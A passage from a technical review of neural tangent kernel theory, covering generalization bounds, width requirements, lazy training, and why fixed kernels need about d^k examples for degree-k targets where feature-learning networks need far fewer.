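| Labels | Upper bound on √(y′H⁻¹y) | Examples needed for a leading term of 0.1 |
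|---|---|---|
| u·x | 3 | 1,800 |
| (u·x)² | 6 | 7,200 |
| (u·x)⁴ | 12 | 28,800 |
| (cos(u·x) − 1)/2 | 1.8 | about 620 |
| (cos(5u·x) − 1)/2 | 557 | about 62 million |

The slowly varying cosine is easier to learn than the linear function, but a cosine that oscillates five times as fast needs about 100,000 times as many examples. These figures are upper bounds and can be loose. In the example with two inputs, the linear functions that fit equal labels and opposite labels have ‖β‖² = 4/3 and 4, respectively. The proof's sharper constant for p = 1 gives label complexities of at most 5.3 and 16, while the true values are 3 and 6.

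The size of the labels also matters. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions in d dimensions, the linear label u·x is typically only about 1/√d, or 0.04 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so always predicting zero gives a loss below 0.1. Scaling the labels up to order one multiplies the required number of examples by d, from 1,800 to about 1.4 million. Inputs that vary mainly along u need no such scaling, so the usefulness of the guarantee depends on the input distribution, even though the inequality is the same for every distribution.

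### Deep networks and the best linear predictor

The noise problem arises because the theorem's bound depends on how hard it is to fit every label. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019) instead compares the trained network with predictors that need not fit the data perfectly. It considers ReLU networks with all L layers trained by one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which takes one step for each of n fresh examples. The output is the network at a randomly chosen step.

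Their reference class contains the linear predictors on the tangent features, f(x; w₀) + Φ(x)·v, in which the part of v belonging to each layer has length at most R/√m. In their scaling the tangent features have length of order √m, so a predictor with R of order one can change the output by order one. For a wide enough network, the expected share of mistakes on new data is at most

4 × (smallest average training loss in the class) + a term of order LR/√n + a term of order √(log(1/δ)/n),

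where the loss is cross-entropy. The training loss measures how well the best linear predictor of limited size can classify the data. The term LR/√n is the price of allowing predictors of that size. Increasing R lowers the training loss and raises the price, and because the theorem holds for any R, one can choose the value that gives the best balance, with a matching step size.

The proof uses standard results on convex optimisation instead of Rademacher complexity. These apply because the network is almost linear in its weights near their starting values, so the loss is almost convex. For any reference weights within the allowed distance of the start, whenever the network's loss on an example exceeds that of the reference weights, the gradient step tends to move the network's weights closer to them. The starting distance is limited, so over n steps the network's average loss exceeds the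 reference loss by at most about LR/√n. Each example is new to the network when it arrives, so this average loss also estimates the true risk.

This version handles noisy labels better, because R can stay small while the noise raises the training loss instead. The constants still make the bound loose. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, even the best possible predictor has an average cross-entropy of about 0.33, and multiplying by 4 gives 1.3. The factor 4 is used to bound the number of mistakes by the cross-entropy, but 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, would be enough and would reduce the figure to 0.47.

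If R is large enough for a linear predictor to fit all the labels, the theorem gives a bound of order L√(y′Θ⁻¹y/n), up to logarithmic factors, where Θ is the Gram matrix of the deep network's tangent kernel. Cao and Gu also allow y to be replaced by any targets with the same signs and absolute values of at least 1, since a prediction of 5 still gives the correct class when the label is 1. For two layers, Θ equals H plus a matrix that comes from training the top layer, and adding this matrix cannot raise the label complexity. For the two inputs at 60 degrees, the label complexity falls from 3 to 0.88 for equal labels and from 6 to 2.76 for opposite labels.

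Cao and Gu calculated √(y′Θ⁻¹y/n), without the factor L and the logarithms, for a five-layer network on the MNIST digits 3 and 8. It was small for true labels, rose with the share of flipped labels, and exceeded 1 when half were flipped, which makes the labels random. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) reviews such results and describes the bounds as informative in their leading term but not tight, with values close to 1 once label corruption exceeds 20 per cent.

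### Faster rates

The bound of Arora and colleagues appears to shrink like 1/√n, but y′H⁻¹y can grow with n. *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) notes that the smallest eigenvalue of H, which appears in the bound, falls as the sample grows. Nitanda and Suzuki (2020), in *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime*, conclude that the true rate is generally slower than 1/√n. The size of this effect depends on the labels, because the smallest eigenvalue enters the remainder only through a logarithm and affects the leading term only if the labels have a component along its eigenvector. For the polynomials above, the label complexity stays bounded, so the bound still shrinks like 1/√n.

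Nitanda and Suzuki obtained faster rates for regression with wide two-layer networks. They used stochastic gradient descent with a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values, and averaged the weights over all steps. The excess squared loss over the best possible then falls like n^(−2rβ/(2rβ + 1)). Here β > 1 describes how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decay, and r, between 1/2 and 1, describes how well the target function matches the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. For a smooth approximation of ReLU and inputs with 10 coordinates, the exponent is −0.53 at r = 1/2 and −0.69 at r = 1. No method can achieve a better rate for all targets of this kind, which lie in the kernel's own function space.

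*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that some linear predictor on the tangent features separates the two classes with a margin γ, meaning that a weight vector of length one gives every input an output with the right sign and a size of at least γ. Scaling this vector to length 1/γ gives outputs of size at least 1, so the label complexity with freely chosen target sizes is at most 1/γ². The bound of Cao and Gu is then of order 1/(γ√n), ignoring depth and logarithms. For the logistic loss, Li and colleagues proved a bound of order L⁶/(γ²n), which is the square of the earlier bound apart from the depth factor. With a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the bound improves from 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring depth and logarithms.

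### Comparison with an unknown smaller network

*Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, 2018) compares the trained network with smaller target networks, which the learner does not need to know. In the two-layer theorem, OPT is the lowest expected loss achieved by any target network with at most p neurons and a sufficiently smooth activation function, such as the sine or the exponential. A wide enough ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent reaches an expected loss of at most OPT + ε. For common smooth activations, the number of examples required is a polynomial in p and log m divided by ε², so it hardly depends on the trained network's width m. The theorem holds for every distribution of suitably normalised inputs.

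This gives a different explanation of the random-label experiment. When a small smooth network could approximately have produced the labels, OPT is low and the wide network generalises. When the labels are random, no target does better than chance on new data and neither does the wide network, although it can still memorise the training set. A wider network can also compete with larger and more complicated targets, which is one reason extra neurons might improve test accuracy.

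Arora and colleagues object that it is hard to check from the data, even after training, whether a good target network exists, whereas the label complexity can be computed. However, the comparison with a target works better under noise, because noise raises OPT without forcing the bound above 1. The two theorems also cover different functions. z·arctan(z/2) satisfies the smoothness condition of Arora and colleagues but not that of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, while the sine has odd powers that the polynomial theorem of Arora and colleagues excludes.

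The two-layer theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues still relies on the linear regime, because its proof replaces the on/off pattern of the neurons during training with their pattern at initialisation. Their three-layer theorem does not rely on that regime, because the weights move so far that the same replacement would make the output meaningless. Its proof uses a second-order approximation of the network instead of the tangent kernel.

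## The conditions the bounds need

Network width does not appear in the bound of Arora and colleagues, but the bound holds only for networks far wider than any in use. It also depends on conditions on the inputs, the starting weights and the step size. Some of these only make the proofs shorter, and later papers removed them. Others make a network behave like its linearisation, so a network that violates them needs a different theory.

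### Inputs of length one, no two of them parallel

The assumption that inputs have unit length is a convenience. Du and colleagues note that their proof also works when the input lengths lie between two positive limits, with a required network width that depends on the ratio of the limits. The lower limit matters because an input of length c has the diagonal entry c²/2 in H, and the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ cannot exceed any diagonal entry. Very short inputs therefore make λ₀ small. An input of length zero always gives an output of zero, because the network has no bias terms.

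Two inputs of length one are parallel if they are identical or opposite. No function can fit identical inputs with different labels. Opposite inputs can also make labels impossible to fit, because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z for ReLU, so g(x) = f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x. Suppose the inputs are the corners of a regular hexagon centred on the origin, with labels alternating between +1 and −1. If a, b and c are consecutive corners, then b = a + c, so g(b) = g(a) + g(c). But if b is labelled −1, fitting the labels requires g(b) = −2 and g(a) = g(c) = 2, which is impossible at any width. Adding a constant coordinate to every input, which gives the neurons biases, removes the problem.

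### The smallest eigenvalue

Du and colleagues proved that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. In their convergence proof, λ₀ sets the minimum speed of training, the maximum distance that neurons move, and how much H can safely change. If λ₀ is zero, gradient descent on the linearised network never fits the part of the labels that lies along the corresponding eigenvector.

Two inputs one degree apart are enough to limit the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, to at most about 0.003. Larger samples contain closer pairs, so λ₀ tends to zero as the training set grows. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) cites a worst-case lower bound on λ₀ of θ/(100n²) for n inputs that are all at least θ away from each other and from each other's opposites. For 1,000 inputs and θ = 0.1, this bound is 10⁻⁹. Arora and colleagues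 therefore assume a non-degenerate data distribution, meaning that λ₀ for n random examples is above a stated value with high probability.

*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a convergence proof for two-layer networks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem's only substantive assumption about the data is that λ₀ is positive. This assumption can fail for unsuitable starting weights. If every weight and bias of a tanh network's hidden neurons starts at zero, the tangent kernel is the ordinary inner product, and H has a zero eigenvalue whenever there are more inputs than coordinates per input. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) gives explicit lower bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of a related matrix, the covariance of an infinitely wide network's random starting outputs, provided that this matrix has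 no zero eigenvalue.

Assuming a positive λ₀ guarantees a fit to every possible labelling, which is more than structured labels need. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks*, showed that a change in the kernel during training disturbs the fit along an eigenvector only if the change is large relative to that eigenvector's eigenvalue. A network can therefore learn the components with large eigenvalues as kernel theory predicts, even if λ₀ is almost zero or the network has fewer weights than training examples. The main theorem of Cao and Gu does not involve λ₀, which enters only when they restate the result in terms of label complexity. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) drops the assumption for deep ReLU networks and still obtains the error rates of kernel methods,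 although the width remains polynomial in the number of examples.

### Starting outputs, step size and the output layer

The bound needs near-zero starting outputs, because large ones lengthen the distance in the bound and add random noise to predictions on new inputs. Arora and colleagues meet this condition with small starting weights, whose standard deviation κ is at most of order λ₀δ/n. Smaller weights make neurons easier to switch on or off, so the required width grows like 1/κ². With 1,000 examples, λ₀ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this factor alone is 4 × 10¹². Zhu avoids this factor by creating neurons in pairs that are identical except for opposite output weights, which makes the starting output exactly zero for starting weights of any size.

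Du and colleagues use a step size of order λ₀/n². A step of size η reduces the squared error by a fraction of about ηλ₀, but their bound on the second-order term can be as large as η²n², so their proof guarantees that the error falls only if η is below about λ₀/n². The linearised network is stable for any step below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of H, and 4/n is always within that limit. For 1,000 examples and λ₀ = 0.05, 4/n is 80,000 times λ₀/n², so the tiny step is an artefact of the proof. Above the stability limit, however, the linearised network does diverge, so a real network that trains successfully with larger steps is not following its linearisation.

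Fixing the output layer simplifies the calculation. Du and colleagues also proved convergence with both layers training, which requires a width larger by a logarithmic factor, and Cao and Gu train every layer. Training the output layer too changes the kernel and the learned function, but not the argument.

### How wide is wide enough

Du and colleagues derive the width in their theorem by comparing two distances. Their proof allows each neuron to move by about λ₀/n², because it bounds the change in H by adding up the changes in all n² entries. During training, a neuron could move by up to about n/(√m λ₀). This stays within the limit only if √m exceeds n³/λ₀², so m must be of order n⁶/λ₀⁴. For 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸. The eigenvalues of H average 1/2, so the smallest, λ₀, is at most 1/2, and dividing by λ₀⁴ multiplies the width by at least 16. Cao and Gu's theorem requires order n⁷ neurons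 per layer, or 10²¹ for the same 1,000 examples. Arora and colleagues trained a 10,000-neuron network on 10,000 images, far below the width their own theorem on training speed requires, where the factor n⁷ alone is 10²⁸.

Zhu calculated the constants for tanh networks and random inputs. With 16 examples in 8 dimensions, the theorem requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons. About 2 × 10⁸ would be enough to bring the starting Gram matrix close to its infinite-width limit, and the rest are needed to keep the matrix nearly constant during training. The computer check confirms the logic of the kernel argument, but the required width is too large for the theorem to apply to any network trained in practice.

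Much of this width is needed only because the proofs are loose. Du and colleagues say that they used only the simplest probability inequalities. Li and colleagues describe a later result of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi in which training converges once the number of weights exceeds the square of the number of examples, or about a million weights for 1,000 examples. In 2022, Bowman and Montúfar still described a width of order n² as the best known for regression with arbitrary labels. Lee and colleagues' residual network had only 1,024 channels per layer, yet it closely tracked its linearisation on 50,000 images.

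### Replacing the eigenvalue with a margin

Ji and Telgarsky reduced the dependence on n to a logarithm for classification with the logistic loss. Instead of a lower bound on λ₀, they assume a positive margin γ like the one in the theorem of Li and colleagues, with one further restriction. In the unit weight vector that separates the classes, the part belonging to each of the m neurons must have length at most 1/√m. In the infinite-width limit, such a margin always exists when no two inputs are parallel.

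The margin saves width in two ways. The network no longer has to match every label exactly, so the distance each neuron travels depends on γ and only logarithmically on n. The proof also limits the share of switched neurons separately for each input, instead of adding up changes over all n² entries of H. The resulting width is of order

(ln(n/δ) + ln(1/ε)²) / γ⁸,

where ε is the target error.

With the paper's explicit constants, 1,000 examples, a margin of 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 8 × 10¹⁴ neurons. Using a thousand times as many examples raises the number of neurons by only 23 per cent, but halving the margin multiplies it by 256. The table compares the requirements without their constants.

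| Result | Loss | Order of width | With 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Squared | n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) | Above 10¹⁸ |
| Cao and Gu | Cross-entropy | n⁷ | 10²¹ |
| Best known for arbitrary labels in 2022, according to Bowman and Montúfar | Squared | n² | 10⁶ |
| Ji and Telgarsky, with γ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.01 | Logistic | (ln(n/δ) + ln(1/ε)²)/γ⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ |

Unlike λ₀, the margin depends on the labels. Ji and Telgarsky proved that for random labels it is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9. The factor 1/γ⁸ is then at least (20n)⁴, so the width is again a large polynomial in n. Structured labels have larger margins, but the formula can still give huge widths. In one of their examples, the label depends only on which of the first two coordinates is nonzero, and the other d − 2 coordinates are random signs. The margin is at least 1/(60d). With a margin of 1/(60d), d = 20 and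 a million examples, the formula gives about 4 × 10³¹ neurons.

Some dependence on the margin is unavoidable. In the same example, when d is at least 20 and the network has at most √(d − 2)/4 neurons, there is an even chance that the initial tangent features cannot separate four suitably chosen data points. A network this narrow might still learn the task, but only by changing its features. The guarantee for test error also requires the margin to hold for almost every data point from the distribution. Random label noise rules this out, because the same input can then appear with either label.

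### Scale instead of width

Width is not what makes training lazy, according to Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They argue that the cause is the scale of the output. In the kernel regime, the loss falls by a large fraction while the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights change by only a small fraction. For the squared loss, this happens when

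(distance from the starting outputs to the labels) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

is much smaller than 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

In the earlier toy model with a single weight w and output w², raising the output by 1 gives a ratio of 1 × 2/2² = 0.5 when w starts at 1, and 1 × 2/20² = 0.005 when it starts at 10. The linear formula was poor in the first case and accurate in the second. Multiplying the output by a large constant α also makes the ratio small. Both derivatives grow by a factor of α, so the ratio shrinks like 1/α as long as the starting output stays near zero. For example, suppose the output is α(w² − 1), w starts at 1, and the target is 1. With α = 1, the linear formula moves w to 1.5, where the output is 1.25. With α = 100, it moves w to 1.005, where the output is 1.0025, so even a model with one weight can be in the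 kernel regime.

Scale alone does not guarantee a perfect fit. Chizat and colleagues proved that a lazy model with too few weights to fit every labelling still converges, but in general only to a local minimum. Fitting arbitrary labels requires at least as many weights as examples, because with fewer, H has a zero eigenvalue.

They then tested whether the kernel regime is desirable. They generated labels with a random network of three ReLU neurons and trained a 50-neuron network on 1,000 inputs with 100 coordinates each. Larger starting weights made training lazier and raised the test loss until it levelled off at the linearised model's loss. In a two-dimensional version of the task, neurons with small starting weights turned towards the directions of the three neurons that generated the labels. This task favours networks that learn features, because the labels depend on only three directions.

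Chizat and colleagues also scaled up the output of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell as α grew and then reached a plateau. The table gives their results for widened networks, next to published results for two methods with fixed features.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised (α = 10⁷) | 61.0% | 61.7% |
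| ResNet, standard training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearised (α = 10⁷) | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Random features | – | 84.2% |
| Hand-designed features | – | 82.3% |

The linearised networks did not fit their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute the lazy VGG-11's low training accuracy to poor conditioning: the linearised model's eigenvalues are so widely spread that gradient descent is very slow in some directions. The comparison therefore reflects both slow training and the limits of fixed features. A linearised network designed to avoid poor conditioning had reached 77.4 per cent, still below both fixed-feature methods in the table.

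### Scalings that keep the neurons moving

The scale of the output also determines whether features can change at infinite width. If a two-layer network multiplies the sum of its m neurons by a factor s(m), and each neuron moves by an amount r, the output changes by about m × s(m) × r. An output change of order one therefore requires each neuron to move by about 1/(m s(m)). With s(m) = 1/√m, this distance is 1/√m, which vanishes as the width grows. With s(m) = 1/m, it is of order one at any width, so the features keep changing. Any factor that shrinks more slowly than 1/m leads to the kernel regime.

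Chizat and colleagues compared the 1/√m and 1/m scalings on the same kind of synthetic task with 100 coordinates. As the width grew, test loss became high with 1/√m but stayed close to zero with 1/m. The infinite-width limit for 1/m is the mean-field limit that Huang and Deng contrast with the kernel regime. In this limit, a partial differential equation describes how the distribution of neurons changes, and gradient descent can reach a global minimum if the starting weights are diverse enough. However, the kernel changes during training, so k(x, X)H⁻¹y no longer gives the predictor and the label complexity no longer gives the distance the weights travel.

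Networks with more than two layers allow less choice of starting variances. Chizat and colleagues note that when such networks are very wide and their weights are independent with mean zero, they need essentially the standard variances to keep their gradients from exploding or vanishing. Those variances lead to the kernel regime as the width grows. Chizat and colleagues accept that sufficiently wide networks are lazy, but argue that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

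## What a fixed kernel cannot take from the data

In the kernel account, predictions and bounds depend on the training inputs and labels, but training never changes the tangent features. Critics often say that the account is insensitive to the distribution of features in the data, which is true only of the tangent features. The precise criticism is that the labels cannot influence which functions a kernel method has available. When the label depends on something the kernel was not built to pick out, such as one unknown direction among many, the method may need far more examples than the task itself requires.

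### Which quantities depend on the data

| Quantity | Depends on training inputs | Depends on training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent features Φ(x) and kernel k(x, x′) | No | No |
| Gram matrix H, its eigenvalues and eigenvectors | Yes | No |
| Functions k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ), from which the predictor is built | Yes | No |
| Coefficients α = H⁻¹y | Yes | Yes |
| Label complexity y′H⁻¹y | Yes | Yes |

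Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* that regression with the tangent kernel leaves out a network's ability to learn features from data. A person can choose an architecture to suit the data, such as a convolutional network for images, but training does not revise that choice.

Whether this matters depends on the target, the function that generates the labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues compare two kernels, min(x, x′) − xx′ and min(x, x′), for learning sin(2πx) from inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. A kernel's eigenfunctions play the same role for the whole input distribution as the eigenvectors of H do for a sample. The eigenvalues of the two kernels shrink at the same rate, but sin(2πx) is an eigenfunction of the first kernel and is spread over infinitely many eigenfunctions of the second. With the best regularisation, the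 squared error falls like 1/n for the first kernel and like 1/n^0.75 for the second.

A fixed kernel can therefore do very well on a target it happens to suit, but it cannot suit many unrelated targets at once. A short counting argument gives an upper limit on the number it can suit.

### Counting dimensions

The kernel predictor is a weighted sum of the n functions k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ). These sums form a space W of at most n dimensions, which depends on the training inputs but not on the labels. This holds for any loss, because each gradient step changes the linearised network's parameters by a combination of the training inputs' tangent features. A nonzero initial output adds one more function to the space.

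Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, turns this observation into a lower bound on the number of examples, using an argument that goes back at least to a 1993 paper by Andrew Barron. The squared size of a function is the average of its square over the input distribution, and two functions are orthogonal if their product averages to zero. Let φ₁, …, φ_N be possible targets, all orthogonal to each other and of size one, and let g₁, …, gᵣ be an orthonormal basis of W, where r is at most n.

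The best approximation to φᵢ within W captures a share ⟨g₁, φᵢ⟩² + … + ⟨gᵣ, φᵢ⟩² of its squared size. Over all N targets, the basis function g₁ contributes ⟨g₁, φ₁⟩² + … + ⟨g₁, φ_N⟩² to the total share. This sum is at most 1, because its terms are the squared components of a function of size one along perpendicular directions. The same bound holds for each of the r basis functions, so the total is at most r, which is at most n. The average share captured per target is therefore at most n/N.

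For example, if three perpendicular unit vectors in three-dimensional space are projected onto a plane through the origin, the squared lengths of the projections always add up to 2. The plane can contain two of the vectors and be perpendicular to the third, or it can capture two thirds of the squared length of each, but it cannot contain all three.

For an average squared error of ε, the number of examples must therefore be at least (1 − ε)N. The bound holds even for the best possible coefficients, so better optimisation or regularisation cannot lower it. The training inputs can be arbitrary and need not be independent, as *The merged-staircase property* (2022) points out. Hsu notes that the learner may even choose them, provided it does so before seeing any labels.

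Hsu's example is the parity functions. Each input is a list of d signs, and the label is the product of the signs in some unknown set of positions. With 100 signs and three relevant positions, there are 161,700 possible targets, all orthogonal, so a kernel method with 10,000 examples can capture at most 6.2 per cent of a target on average. If the learner can pick the inputs, other efficient algorithms can learn any parity from a number of examples polynomial in d, even with noisy labels, but a kernel method still needs at least (1 − ε)2ᵈ examples to guarantee error ε on every parity.

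### A target that depends on one direction

The same argument applies to smooth functions of continuous inputs. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Every function on the sphere is a sum of orthogonal parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. The degree-k part, called a harmonic, is a polynomial of degree k that is orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree. For example, the cubic harmonic along a unit vector u is (u·x)³ − 3(u·x)/(d + 2), up to scale.

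The space of degree-k harmonics has dimension N, which is roughly dᵏ/k!. For d = 100 and k = 3, there are 171,700 products of three coordinates, including those that repeat a coordinate. On the sphere, 100 combinations of these reduce to linear functions because the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, which leaves N = 171,600. The table shows the resulting limits for any kernel.

| Degree k | N for d = 100 | Largest average share captured with 10,000 examples | Fewest examples that could capture 90% |
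|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 90 |
| 2 | 5,049 | 100% | 4,545 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 5.8% | 154,440 |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 0.23% | about 4 million |

One might hope that a target depending on a single direction u escapes these limits, since it is so much simpler than a general harmonic. It does not. Let Y₁, …, Y_N be an orthonormal basis of the degree-k harmonics. An identity that Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) use in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* shows that the harmonic along u, scaled to size one, is

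[Y₁(u)Y₁(x) + … + Y_N(u)Y_N(x)] / √N,

where the u in Yᵢ(u) is a point on the sphere like any input. Averaged over all directions u, each squared coefficient is 1/N and the product of two different coefficients is zero, because the Yᵢ are orthonormal. The one-direction targets are therefore spread evenly over all N dimensions. A fixed function of size one captures at most 1/N of such a target on average, and n of them capture at most n/N. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, a kernel predictor misses at least 94 per cent of a cubic harmonic that depends on one direction.

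This limit is an average over directions, so a kernel built around one particular u could still learn the target along that u. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights has no preferred direction, because its value stays the same when both inputs are rotated together. With randomly drawn training inputs, its expected performance is therefore the same for every u, and the limit applies to each direction separately. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021) uses a similar symmetry to turn a statement about a large family of functions into one about a single explicit function.

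The limit applies to squared error and does not carry over directly to classification. A classifier uses only the sign of the prediction, which can be right on most inputs even when the prediction captures little of the target's squared norm.

### About dᵏ examples for degree k

Ghorbani and colleagues proved a sharper result for uniform inputs on the sphere and kernels with this rotation symmetry. As d grows, a kernel method with somewhat fewer than dᵏ examples captures essentially none of the target's components of degree k or higher. With somewhat more than dᵏ examples, kernel ridge regression (kernel regression with a penalty on the norm) recovers all components up to degree k. Between d² and d³ examples, it therefore learns only the best quadratic approximation to the target. The theorem applies to each target individually and to tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth.

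With a penalty close to zero, the predictor can fit even noisy labels almost exactly without much increase in test error. The high-degree part of the kernel acts on the training inputs almost like a constant added to the diagonal of H, so it absorbs the noise there and has little effect on predictions elsewhere. The bound of Arora and colleagues, which exceeds 1 for noisy labels, can therefore greatly overestimate the test error that noise causes. The limit on degree still applies.

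A small width restricts the linearised network in the same way, because m neurons provide only md tangent features. When m is well below d², these features cannot capture any part of a cubic harmonic, however large the sample. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted linearised networks with shifted ReLU neurons to simple polynomials in 30 and 50 dimensions. The test error fell as the sample grew when the target was a sum of squares with mixed signs, but the model did no better than a constant prediction on a sum of cubic terms xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ. An ordinary network can approximate both functions with a number of neurons proportional to d.

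Arora and colleagues' bound for polynomial labels grows in the same way. For linear labels on uniform inputs, scaling the labels up to order one multiplied the required number of examples by d. For labels proportional to (u·x)ᵖ with even p, the same scaling multiplies it by about dᵖ, so the bound becomes informative only once n reaches order dᵖ. Ghorbani and colleagues' lower limit has the same exponent, so a better proof could improve the constants but not remove the dᵖ.

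The polynomial theorem leaves out odd powers above 1 because a two-layer ReLU network without biases cannot capture any part of a higher odd harmonic, such as a cubic one. This holds at any sample size, whether or not the network's features change. With biases or a shifted ReLU, the dᵏ requirement applies to odd degrees too.

For some targets, dᵏ examples is a reasonable number. An arbitrary cubic harmonic in 100 dimensions has 171,600 free coefficients, and no method could learn all of them from far fewer examples. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (Nichani, Bai and Lee, 2022) accordingly describes the tangent kernel as minimax optimal for dense polynomials, meaning no method does better on the worst target of that kind. By contrast, a cubic harmonic along one direction u has only about 100 unknowns, the coordinates of u, yet the kernel needs as many examples for it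 as for an arbitrary one.

This criticism also applies to the optimal rates of Nitanda and Suzuki, which are worst-case rates over a class of targets defined by the kernel. As Li, Zhang and colleagues point out, a method can have the best worst-case rate and still be much slower than necessary on a particular target.

The results are not specific to the sphere. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proves that linear methods need at least order dᴰ examples to learn a degree-D function of a few unknown coordinates, whether the inputs are random signs or Gaussian. All these input distributions treat every direction alike. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) found that the requirement is milder when the inputs vary mainly along a few directions.

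### Rotation symmetry is not enough to explain the gap

The tangent kernel's rotation symmetry alone cannot explain these limits, because ordinary training has the same symmetry. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, showed that rotating all the training and test inputs in the same way does not change the predictions of a fully connected network trained by gradient descent from Gaussian weights, up to the randomness of its starting weights. Rotating the inputs and the starting first-layer weights together rotates the first-layer weights at every later step, which leaves the outputs unchanged, and rotation does not change the Gaussian distribution of the starting weights. The result holds at any depth and width, and with momentum or a penalty on the squared weights, but not for optimisers such as Adam, which treat each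 coordinate separately.

The symmetry can reduce accuracy. Suppose each input has d coordinates, of which one, chosen uniformly at random, is +1 or −1 and the rest are zero. The label is the sign of the nonzero coordinate. After d/2 examples, at least half of the coordinates have been zero in every training input. Reflecting one of these coordinates leaves the training set unchanged but flips any new input that is nonzero there, along with its label. A learner with the symmetry therefore does no better than chance on such inputs, and is wrong on at least a quarter of all new inputs.

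Li, Zhang and Arora also give a harder task with Gaussian inputs, in which the label says whether the first half of the coordinates has a larger sum of squares than the second half. Any learner with the symmetry needs on the order of d² examples, while a suitable convolutional network needs a number that does not grow with d. This d² requirement applies to fully connected networks both in and out of the kernel regime.

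So the symmetry cannot explain why a kernel does worse than a trained fully connected network. The difference appears when the label depends on one direction of the input. According to a result that Ghorbani and colleagues cite, gradient descent on a single neuron can learn a target that is itself a single neuron from about d log d examples, while a kernel with the symmetry keeps a nonzero error at any sample size of the form dᵏ. Neither method is given the direction in advance, but the neuron can turn towards it during training, which leaves only a function of one variable to learn. The tangent features stay spread over all directions, regardless of the labels.

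Learning an unknown direction is not always easy, even for methods that adapt to the data. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) studies targets that depend on a single direction of rotationally symmetric inputs, analysing each harmonic degree separately. When degree 1 or 2 is the easiest to exploit, one algorithm achieves both the smallest sample size and the shortest running time. For some other input distributions, probably no algorithm achieves both.

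### Pretraining in the kernel regime

Practitioners often pretrain a network on one task with plenty of data and then fine-tune it on another with less. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues that a network in the kernel regime gains little from this. Pretraining helps when neurons learn to respond to patterns that are also useful in the new task, such as curves or parts of grammar. In the infinite-width limit, neurons keep their starting functions, so a neuron could detect cars only if it happened to do so before training.

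The formula for the trained network in the kernel regime makes the argument exact. If pretraining produces the function f₁, and the new task has inputs X₂, labels y₂ and Gram matrix H₂, then the final predictor is

f₂(x) = f₁(x) + k(x, X₂)H₂⁻¹(y₂ − f₁(X₂)).

Pretraining affects the second stage only through f₁, which replaces the random starting function. If f₁ already predicts the new labels y₂, the second stage has nothing left to learn. If f₁ predicts their opposites, the second stage has to fit 2y₂. The label complexity of 2y₂ is four times that of y₂, so pretraining has made the task harder.

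Counting dimensions gives a limit here as well. If the starting output is zero, f₁ is a sum of kernel functions at the n₁ pretraining inputs, so f₂ lies in a space that has at most n₁ + n₂ dimensions and does not depend on any labels. Suppose both tasks depend on the same unknown direction u in 100 dimensions, and the new target is the cubic harmonic along u. With 10,000 pretraining examples and 10,000 new ones, f₂ captures at most 12 per cent of the target on average over u, even if the pretraining labels reveal u completely.

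In the post's comments, one commenter asked why hidden neurons should stay fixed if the output can change. The post's author replied that each neuron's change vanishes as the width grows, however long training lasts. The commenter accepted this but suggested that the useful features might be combinations of many neurons. The author agreed that some combinations change, in particular the one weighted by the output's derivatives, but argued that almost all others do not.

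The commenter's better objection was that transfer is still possible when the kernel doesn't change. A better starting function can speed up training, and when many functions fit the new data, the starting function influences which one the network learns. Both points follow from the formula for f₂, so the author withdrew the claim that transfer is impossible and claimed instead that the kernel regime allows only minimal transfer. If both tasks involve eyes, for example, the first task helps with the second only if eyes affect the output in the same way in both. Reversing the sign of the new target turns the benefit into a harm.

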